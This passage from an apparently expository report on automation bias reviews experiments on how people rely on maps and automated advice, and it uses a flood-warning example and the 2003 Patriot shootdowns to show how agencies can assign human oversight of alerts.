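Cues helped participants find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect Yeh and Wickens call attentional tunneling. Both the benefit and the tunneling were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Participants relied more on the cues when realism was greater, but only if the cues were reliable.

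This is weaker evidence for visual authority than it first appears. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), an earlier conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment, concludes that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reaches the same conclusion and offers another explanation. The more realistic scenes made targets harder to see, so participants may have relied on the cues without finding the system any more believable.

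These explanations call for different remedies. If realism makes a damage map more believable, an agency could make the map look rougher. If people can't find rubble in a detailed photograph, a rougher look won't help, and they need a sharper image or more time. Relying on a cue that is always right is sensible, but people stop looking for things it doesn't mark. A crew that follows a model's red boxes across an aerial photograph may find every boxed building but overlook a washed-out bridge that the model was never meant to detect, which would be an omission error.

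With only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of realism on trust. It also tested trained military staff searching for targets, a task quite unlike deciding whether to evacuate a street.

### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

If maps look objective because they look clean, showing the model's uncertainty should make readers more careful. Agencies can compute and store that uncertainty, but readers may still misinterpret it.

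The best-known example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's forecast track. It shows where the storm's center may go, and it widens over time because forecasts are less accurate several days ahead. The Hurricane Center has traditionally sized it from recent forecast errors, so that the center would have stayed inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone does not show how large the storm will be.

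*Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski, Boone and colleagues, 2016) examined how non-experts read hurricane forecast displays. A later study, *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, used two of those display types, the cone and an ensemble display that draws many possible tracks as separate lines. It analyzed answers from 179 undergraduates, each of whom saw one type of display and judged either the storm's size or its intensity. Viewers could mistake the cone's width for information about size, so that a forecast growing less certain looked like a storm growing larger. The ensemble display led to judgments that better matched the underlying probabilities, but people who judged the risk at a single point could give too much weight to an individual line. A resident whose town lies under one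 of the lines might feel more threatened than someone in the gap between two.

People can also misread the cone's edge as the limit of danger. The storm's center leaves the cone about a third of the time, and even when it stays inside, wind, rain and flooding can reach far beyond the edge. Two families a mile apart on either side of the line face nearly the same risk, but the one inside may prepare while the one outside does not. Similarly, a cut-off on a damage map can put two houses with scores of 0.48 and 0.52 in different categories, although their scores are nearly equal. The judgments of size and intensity don't show how often people misread the cone's edge this way.

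Uncertainty layers on hazard maps can backfire more seriously. *Trust in maps* describes an experiment by Kübler, Richter and Fabrikant (2020) in which non-experts chose a house to buy using maps of hazard risk, some of which showed how uncertain the risk levels were. Participants were twice as likely to choose a house in a high-risk area when the map showed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that showing uncertainty lowered trust in the risk levels, though not in the map itself. Participants seem to have treated uncertainty as a reason to discount the danger, but an uncertain risk level may be too low as well as too high. An official who discounted a faintly drawn flood area beside a campsite in the same way would leave the campers there.

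Showing uncertainty had better results in experiments with line charts. Joslyn and colleagues (2013) asked participants to act as weather service staff and decide whether to issue a frost warning. Those who saw probabilistic forecasts issued more warnings, predicted temperatures closer to the forecast and were more than twice as likely to say they trusted the charts. Padilla and colleagues (2023) found that charts of COVID-19 forecasts seemed more trustworthy with confidence intervals than with a median alone.

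A safeguard against automation bias, however, needs readers to trust the map less where the model is unsure. In the COVID-19 experiment, people did give lower ratings to charts on which the forecasts disagreed most, but only about a fifth said that disagreement had influenced them. Most went by the number of forecasts, and generally trusted a chart more when it had more of them. An uncertainty display could make readers who respond this way more confident in the whole map, including its errors. Interns at a marketing company responded more usefully in a small study by Guo and colleagues (2019). They used a system that predicted how customers would react to an email, and considered alternative predictions more when the system marked its first choice as uncertain.

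### Stated trust and measured reliance

Most of these findings rest on people's own reports of how much they trust a picture. *Trust in maps* covers 25 studies, only eight of which were about maps. Twenty of the 25 asked participants to report their trust, most often with a single question such as a rating from one to five, and only four inferred it from a decision. A participant rating a map has nothing at stake and no conflicting gauge reading to ignore, so her rating can't show whether she would trust the map over the gauge.

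The trust people say they have in a map can differ from the trust their choices suggest. Xiong and colleagues (2019) had participants act as fire dispatchers looking for the fastest route, with either a simple map of the recommended route or a complex one that included alternatives. Participants were more likely to choose a map they found clear, thorough and open about its information, but only perceived openness strongly predicted how much they said they trusted it. Elhamdadi and colleagues (2022) found closer agreement between stated trust and behavior. The money participants allocated after viewing charts of two companies' strategies predicted their stated trust, although the allocations may have reflected trust in the companies rather than in the charts.

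People may also be wrong about what makes them trust a map. Participants in a study by Skarlatidou and colleagues (2013) ranked a clear legend first among ten guidelines for trustworthy online maps. But when Meier (2017) put maps with and without legends into news stories, the legend made no difference to the stories' credibility.

There is even less evidence for the central claim, that people trust maps more than other formats. Case, Prestby and Gartner, in *Elements of Trust in Maps*, know of only one study that compared them, also by Meier. Readers found news stories with maps more credible than stories with only text or with other visualizations, but the differences were not statistically significant. Case and colleagues also say that other evidence favors visualizations over text, and cite an experiment by Tal and Wansink (2016) in which a simple chart made a drug advertisement more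 believable. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) reran that experiment four times and found no such effect. *Trust in maps* reports their failure to replicate it, but neither *Elements of Trust in Maps* nor Prestby's later paper on the five reasons mentions it where it cites the original. Mason and Azzam (2019) found that readers trusted reports on a college diversity program more without visualizations.

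None of these experiments compared the same AI advice shown as a map and as text or a table. A simple test could give three groups of duty officers the same 50 flood predictions, five of them wrong, along with gauge readings that contradict the wrong ones. One group would see a polished map, another a rough sketch map and the third a list of addresses. If the officers with the polished map followed more of the wrong predictions than those with the sketch, the difference would measure how much the map's visual authority affects what people do, rather than what they say about it. Officers with the list might follow more or fewer wrong predictions than those with a map, because a hilltop house wrongly marked as flooded is easy to spot on a map and almost impossible to spot in a list of addresses.

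## What experiments show about reliance on automated advice

### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance is the error rate with wrong advice minus the error rate with no advice on the same cases. Suppose duty officers must judge which of 50 streets are passable, and a flood model is wrong about ten of them. Officers who have only gauges and phone calls misjudge two of those ten streets, or 20%. Officers who also see the model's answers misjudge five, or 50%, so overreliance is 30 percentage points.

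How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of bias, because it includes agreement with correct answers. If the officers with the model accept all 40 of its correct answers and five of its ten wrong ones, they agree with it on 90% of the 50 streets. Only three of those 45 agreements come from overreliance, since 40 are correct and the other two are mistakes that officers also make without advice.

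Both groups need to judge the same streets because models and people often find the same cases hard. A street hidden under trees, for example, may be hard for both the officer and the model to judge. Comparing the 50% with the officers' average error rate over all 50 streets would attribute to the advice some errors caused by the difficulty of the streets.

The opposite error is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. People rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and follow the first and reject the second. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies measure neither error and only compare whether people make better decisions with AI than alone. That can hide a lot of overreliance, because a model that is usually right will raise average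 accuracy even if people accept all its mistakes.

In many experiments, every participant gives an answer, sees the advice and may then revise the answer, so there is no group without advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the first answer disagreed with the AI's, because someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. For quantities such as water depth, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. An officer who estimates 1.0 meter, sees a prediction of 2.0 and settles on 1.4 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. Whether that is too much depends on how good the model is.

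### The flight-simulator studies

Psychologists first measured these errors in simulated cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. But pilots can also miss faults through ordinary inattention. To separate those errors from ones caused by automation, Skitka compared students with an automated aid to students without one in *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center.

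Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge or waypoint needed a response and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

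Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. By the measure above, overreliance on the aid to announce events was 38 percentage points. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The other group received no instructions, so there is no baseline for the 65%.

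Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer right on the 12 that it did not. At those rates, the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20 events instead of 12. Domain shift could raise a damage model's error rate past a similar break-even point without anyone in the operations center knowing.

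The students let the aid do much of their monitoring even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%.

In another experiment, Skitka gave 70 students the evidence instead of requiring them to look for it. They read about an aircraft in trouble. Its computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose an engine 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had made commission errors because they failed to check the gauges, rather than because they read and dismissed them. If so, putting the river gauge reading beside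 the flood map could prevent some errors. But it is easier to be rational about a written scenario than during a flight, and some students consistently favored the computer or the gauges.

### Identifying aircraft

Cummings (2004) raised similar concerns about displays for retargeting missiles in flight, a task that leaves an operator little time to question the computer. Much of this research involved small groups of specialists, but Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024).

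Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. It was randomly correct or incorrect.

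Among people who received AI advice, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

These figures measure changed answers, though, and a person who changes her answer may be correcting a mistake. In the five practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has no contrary evidence to ignore, so the curve shows who defers to AI but not whether that deference is bias.

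Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated probability of switching to its answer was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the survey participants.

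Military training may explain the gap, since the estimate already adjusts for sex, age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar than when the public took it three years earlier.

### Medical images

*Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), tested a task closer to reading a damage map. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI model. The researchers used a working model, so its errors were real. It did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from datasets unlike its training data. An answer counted as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25%, the minimum percentage of tumor cells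 for a common genetic test.

AI improved the experts' accuracy on average, but in 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. This figure isn't directly comparable to the students' 65% because it is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the model was right. It may also overstate bias, since experts who look at an image twice may give answers on different sides of 25% even without advice. No group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

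The model's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first judgment did. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. But giving independent advice about half the weight is often sensible, so a shift of this size doesn't by itself prove bias.

They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%. The effect in the flight simulator was far larger, perhaps because the students had several tasks to do at once and no professional experience with any of them.

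### What makes people rely more or less

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on AI predictions of students' performance. With 10 seconds to decide, participants disagreed with 48% of the wrong predictions. With 25 seconds, they disagreed with 67% but still accepted the other third.

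Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time limits did not make experts switch to wrong answers more often, but the wrong answers were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. They also note that automation bias mostly appears when people have several tasks at once, but can occur with a single task if the output is hard to check.

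The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions they believed came from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favorably. An official who can accept a damage map with one click but must fill in a form to change how a building is marked has a similar reason to leave errors alone.

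People catch fewer errors when a system is nearly always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), in which participants consistently made more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better flood model could therefore make fewer mistakes while officials caught a smaller share of them.

Trust, like distrust, can carry over from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of driver-assistance systems in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust in it over to other systems, which may have warranted less.

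People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when AI systems agree on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI models. Wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, but the rate rose to over 10% when the models agreed on the wrong answer. Damage models trained on the same data can share errors, so an official who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident.

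Expertise generally reduces reliance on advice but may not help people notice what a system has missed. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a similar result for radiologists reading mammograms, but also a study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible explanation is that experts are better at recognizing a wrong answer when the system gives one, but have also spent years using systems in which the absence of an alert meant there was no problem.

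**Accountability.** Students in Skitka's simulator who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But students who had come to depend on the aid may have described their behavior that way afterwards, so the correlations don't show that the feeling caused the errors.

Making people aware of an observer can also worsen their decisions. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. Concern about how their choices looked to someone they had just met distorted their decisions and led to fewer correct answers. A duty officer who expects an inquiry may choose what is easiest to defend, whether that means following the official map or ignoring it.

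Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. In a further simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews who shared responsibility for monitoring made no fewer errors than people working alone.

**Judging before seeing the advice** gives people something to compare it with. In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the model later. Answering first does not eliminate overreliance, since participants in the aircraft tests always did so and some still switched to wrong answers. Tests that ask for an unaided answer first may also understate reliance in a real operations center, where the flood map is often the first thing an officer sees.

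### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This reluctance, called algorithm aversion, is one cause of disuse.

Rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a model that combined several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected 28% of the correct advice but followed 61% of the wrong advice. They correctly accepted or rejected the advice in 64% of trials, so they would have done better by accepting all of it.

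That comparison depends on the model's accuracy. Participants overrode wrong advice more often than correct advice, so their doubts carried some information. If they had overridden wrong and correct advice at the same rates with a model that was right only half the time, they would have relied on it appropriately in about 55% of trials, compared with 50% for someone who never overrode it. Whether an agency should encourage overrides therefore depends on how accurate its model is in the current disaster.

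The aircraft experiments' figures, which seem to show a great deal of aversion to AI advice, are doubtful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the number of trials, 1,592 for the public, is almost exactly what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five rounds and AI advice in 45% of them). If so, the percentages include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

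Aversion has also had serious consequences outside the laboratory. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

Where automation is reliably better than people, an organization may forbid them to intervene. The US Navy, for example, instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. The Navy can do this because it has launched these aircraft many times under similar conditions. An agency using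 a damage model in a kind of disaster it has never mapped before lacks comparable experience.

### Remedies and their costs

**Cognitive forcing** means making people think before they can accept advice. A system might withhold its recommendation until users have given their own answer, or ask them to explain why the advice might be wrong. According to earlier research summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

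According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an earlier study found that the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In an emergency, staff may look for ways around these designs.

In the tornado town example, the damage map had 900 red buildings, so an extra 15 seconds on each, the difference between Rastogi's two time limits, would take one reviewer three hours and 45 minutes. Rastogi and colleagues tried to limit the added time by giving people longer when the AI's confidence was low and less time when it was high. Together with explanations, this made people less attached to the AI's predictions and improved accuracy. But the method depends on accurate confidence scores. After a domain shift, a model may give wrong predictions high confidence scores,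 and reviewers would then have less time to catch those mistakes.

**Explanations** help if they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Highlighting the cracked corner of a roof might help because a reviewer can look at that corner at once, but a paragraph about image texture probably would not. Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice more often.

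In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw only the model's advice relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of trials. This rose to 63.9% with explanations, and to 66.9% when participants also saw what each kind of data suggested separately. The rate rose because participants followed the model more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If the model had been wrong in most cases, the same explanations would have made their reliance less appropriate.

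Some designers instead show people the evidence without a recommendation. This avoids giving wrong advice but can also remove the benefit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested both approaches with 35 people who treat medical emergencies and had to decide whether patients needed life-saving interventions. AI-generated summaries with recommendations improved their decisions, while summaries alone made no significant difference. An experiment this small could have missed a slight benefit from summaries alone.

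Training works better when it describes the errors people tend to make than when it tells them to be careful. Skitka's experiment with 144 students compared three kinds of training. Students told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, and those also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only the training about errors made a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

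Even after the best training, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and no form of training reduced omission errors. The experiment measured only these two types of error, so it can't show whether training also made students more likely to ignore correct instructions. It also didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond the session, which matters for officials who may train months before a flood.

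**Deferral** means the model gives no answer when its confidence is low and leaves the case to a person. This prevents overreliance in those cases, but people also lose some correct advice. Suppose the flood model defers on 15 of the 50 streets, including six of the ten it would have got wrong. If overreliance is 30 percentage points, withholding those six wrong answers prevents about two mistakes. But the officers also lose nine correct answers. If they misjudge 20% of those streets on their own, they make about two new mistakes, so they have to check 15 streets themselves with no gain in accuracy. Deferral helps only if the model can predict fairly well where it will be wrong. The officers also have to notice that it has deferred, since a street left uncolored can look safe.

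## Who may intervene, and at which point: in the loop, on the loop and in command

A flood model that refers uncertain streets to an officer helps only if the officer has the authority and time to decide. Agencies usually describe that authority as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command. These labels don't specify who may act, at what step, on what evidence or by what time, so a warning system described by any of them can still have nobody able to stop a wrong alert.

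### Three forms of control

With a human in the loop, the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. In its December 2025 review, SAPEA describes AI in this arrangement as offering recommendations that someone must actively choose to carry out. A flood alert, for example, would wait in a queue until the duty officer released it.

With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. The system sends the alert automatically if it is for a river and a water level the agency has cleared for automatic warnings. The officer can stop the alert if she acts quickly, or withdraw it afterwards.

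The difference matters most when the officer does nothing, perhaps because she is on the phone to a hospital. An in-the-loop system then leaves a correct alert in the queue and nobody gets a warning, while an on-the-loop system sends out a wrong one. An agency that fears missed floods more than false alarms may therefore prefer on-the-loop control, even though it sounds less cautious.

According to SAPEA, in-the-loop approval leaves the decision with a human only if the person approving can understand and question the advice. On-the-loop control relies on supervisors to notice when they need to step in, which the students in Skitka's study often failed to do when their aid gave no alert.

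SAPEA also describes human-out-of-the-loop systems, which run without routine oversight, although people can typically still switch them off. It interprets the EU AI Act as prohibiting them for high-risk uses.

SAPEA's configurations don't include human-in-command. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI define it, under *Human Agency and Oversight*, as the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. People in command decide whether, where and for what purpose an agency uses the system, and they can end its use.

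Human-in-command governs the decision to use the system, so an agency can combine it with either of the other forms. A county might let its flood model send notices to boat owners automatically, require an officer to approve evacuation alerts, and forbid the model's use below a dam that the developers never modeled. A human would be on the loop for the boat notices and in the loop for the evacuation alerts, and the people who made all three rules would be in command. Their command could be nominal, however. A county board that approved the model three years ago and has seen no error figures since has little basis for deciding whether to keep it.

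Sources define on-the-loop control differently. The 2019 guidelines include intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring while it runs. SAPEA uses the term only for supervision of the running system, as does In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary that summarizes the guidelines. A supplier could call a product human-on-the-loop because engineers reviewed it during development, while the county that buys it expects someone to monitor it around the clock. The guidelines also state that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

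### Seven intervention points in one flood warning

An intervention point is a step, fixed in advance, at which a named person may check, change, block or withdraw an output. The following invented example shows how many such points a single warning can have.

Every 15 minutes, a county's model uses rain radar and upstream river gauges to forecast the water level at the town bridge. When the probability that the river will top the embankment passes a cut-off, software maps the streets likely to flood and drafts a text alert. Suppose the probability passes the cut-off at 8 p.m., with water due in the first streets at 2 a.m. Residents need three hours to move themselves and their belongings, and the texts take up to ten minutes to reach everyone, so the alert must go out by 10:50 p.m. Crews need half an hour to reach residents who can't leave without help and two hours to move them, so they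 must set out by 11:30 p.m.

| Intervention point | Who acts | On what information | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area of use | Emergency director | Tests on this river's past floods, and a list of untested conditions such as ice jams | Before the flood season, and after any change to the model or the river |
| Input check | Duty hydrologist | Whether gauges and radar are working and agree with one another | 8:15 p.m., before anyone relies on the forecast |
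| Cut-off | Emergency director, advised by hydrologists | Past misses and false alarms, and the harm from each | Before the flood season |
| Approval to publish | Duty officer | The forecast, new gauge readings and reports from the riverbank | 10:50 p.m. |
| Dispatch of crews | Incident commander | The map, residents' calls and crews' radio reports | 11:30 p.m. |
| Recall | Duty officer | Evidence that contradicts the published alert | Within minutes of confirming the error |
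| Suspension | Emergency director or the deputy on call | Signs that the same fault will recur | Before the next forecast, at most 15 minutes away |

The director decides the permitted area of use when there is no flood and she has time to read the test results. She has to consider what the model should do as well as what it can do. For this, SAPEA borrows from research on human control the concept of a "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it is morally acceptable for a system to operate. Even if the county's model predicted water depths well enough to rank streets for rescue, the director could refuse to let the ranking determine who is rescued first, since SAPEA advises against leaving morally difficult trade-offs to AI.

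The input check requires no opinion about the forecast. If a gauge has reported exactly 2.31 meters for three hours of heavy rain, it has probably jammed. A hydrologist who notices this at 8:15 can rerun the model without that gauge. If nobody notices until the duty officer reviews the alert, the rerun takes up some of her time, and if nobody notices until midnight, the county has to recall a published map. Early checks are easier to act on, but later checks can use more evidence about the flood itself, because by 10 p.m. someone may have walked along the embankment.

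The cut-off determines which cases reach the duty officer. If the probability is below it, the software drafts no alert for her to approve. A cut-off that is too high can therefore keep a real flood from reaching her, even though no one decided to skip her approval.

Automation bias is most likely to matter at the approval step. If the approving officer has only the map, she can check its spelling but not its flood forecast. If she also has the gauge readings and a phone number for someone at the riverbank, and uses them, her approval is a real check.

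An incident commander who receives an approved map can still send a boat elsewhere. If he learns by radio that one of the marked streets is dry, he can act on that without waiting for a corrected map.

The county also has to decide who has authority over recall and suspension at night. If only the director can suspend the model and she is asleep, the model keeps running until someone wakes her. The county can easily solve this by naming a deputy.

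Spreading the intervention points among several people also creates a risk that nobody does a check. The officer may assume that the hydrologist checked the gauges, while the hydrologist expects the officer to catch anything odd. Older models for dividing work between people and machines don't capture this risk because, as SAPEA points out, they assume a single operator in a stable setting. Crises involve many people and machines, and handing more tasks to AI can leave each person with a poorer picture of what is happening. SAPEA recommends identifying decision points clearly and keeping a traceable log of decisions. With a log, the officer could see at 10 p.m. that nobody had done the input check.

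### How much time a review needs

A deadline is useful only if a person can meet it. Review is possible when

T > n + u + d + s

where T is the time available, n the time to notice that a case needs attention, u the time to understand it, d the time to decide and s the time to deliver the result. The time available runs from the model's output to the last moment at which a warning would still help. It equals the time until the hazard arrives minus the time that people need to protect themselves.

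On the county's main river, T is six hours minus three, or 180 minutes. Suppose the officer takes 10 minutes to notice the draft alert, 20 to compare it with the gauges and phone the riverbank, and 10 to decide, and delivery takes another 10. That totals 50 minutes and leaves 130, so she could wait for eight more forecasts. But the water might come earlier than predicted, and more people will be asleep if the alert goes out at 10:50 p.m. instead of 8:50.

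The same county may have a steep side valley where water arrives an hour after the model's output and residents need 30 minutes to walk uphill. T is then only 30 minutes, too short for the 50-minute review. But if the county already has an officer at the screen, with a checklist and a prewritten message, the four steps might take 2, 5, 3 and 5 minutes, or 15 in all. Whether a human can be in the loop thus depends on staffing and preparation as well as on the hazard, and the county has to pay for someone to sit at that screen on every night of heavy rain.

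This preparation can fail when several alerts arrive at once. Suppose 12 side valleys pass their cut-offs together and the officer needs ten minutes for each alert. She can release the first after 10 minutes and the second after 20. Delivery takes another five minutes, so both reach residents in time. The third reaches them after 35 minutes, which is too late, and the other nine arrive even later. An exercise with only one alert would not reveal this problem.

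Earthquake warnings leave only seconds to act. Sensors near the epicenter detect the first, weaker waves, and an electronic alert outruns the stronger waves, which travel at roughly 3.5 kilometers per second and reach a town 100 kilometers away in about 29 seconds. If the system needs eight seconds to detect the earthquake and compute an alert, and people need five to get under a table, that leaves a T of 16 seconds. Delivery might take another five. An officer would then have 11 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and decide, and every second she used would leave residents less time to spare. At 50 kilometers, T is about one second, so even a fully automatic alert would arrive too late to give everyone time to take cover.

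A person in the loop can't usefully approve an earthquake alert, and a supervisor on the loop can't stop it in time. People in command can still decide beforehand where the system may send alerts and how strong the predicted shaking must be to trigger one, check the sensors every day, and suspend the system after a false alarm. They can also send a correction, which might reach people while they are still taking cover.

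For hazards that allow minutes rather than seconds, an agency can create time for a veto by briefly holding each automatic alert. A five-minute hold gives the supervisor that long to notice, understand and block a mistake, but it also delays every correct alert. The agency could also change the default at the deadline. The county's software could hold the main-river alert for approval until 10:50 p.m. and then send it unless someone had rejected it. The alert would start with a human in the loop and end with one on the loop. The director would have to decide in advance that an unreviewed alert was better than none.

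Meeting the time condition doesn't ensure a good review, since even the participants with more time in Rastogi's experiment accepted many wrong predictions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 or 23 March (sources differ) and a US Navy F/A-18. All three crew members died. Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, says that one aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other for a ballistic missile.

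The Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators had learned to trust the software. That comes close to human-on-the-loop control, although people had a part in both decisions to fire. US Central Command found that the crew who hit the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defense and within existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

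The Board's public summary doesn't give the time either crew had or list time pressure among the causes. The pressure follows from what the crews believed. Someone who thinks a missile is heading for her own radar has to decide before it lands, and she may die if she waits for better evidence. In terms of the time condition, T was short, and the evidence needed to understand the case was hard to get.

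Two possible sources of contrary evidence worked badly. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder. The data links between air defense systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone", in the Defense Science Board's words. Kahn and colleagues rightly treat the Patriot case as an example of commission error, since the crews acted on wrong identifications. It is less clear whether this was automation bias, because the crews may have had little contrary evidence available. CNAS (2017), a report from a Washington think tank, calls the causes a complex mix of human and machine failures.

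The number of friendly aircraft made mistakes likely even if the system seldom erred. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. A tiny error rate per aircraft was enough to produce two shootdowns. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft among 11 targets. The same effect occurs on a damage map where intact buildings greatly outnumber destroyed ones.

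Commanders could have reduced that risk before any crew faced a decision. According to the Defense Science Board, an automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks, but the Patriots in Iraq encountered few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a system unable to tell missiles from airplanes needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. Such rules limit where a system may be used, and they work however little time a crew has. The Board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft.

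The Board's other remedy was more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. But it expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators even less time for each target. An extra approval step would not help a crew who still lacked a reliable way to identify the aircraft. One answer would be to vary control with the situation, using automatic fire under a heavy missile attack and human approval when most of what is in the air is friendly. Somebody in command would have to choose between the two modes and notice when the situation had changed.

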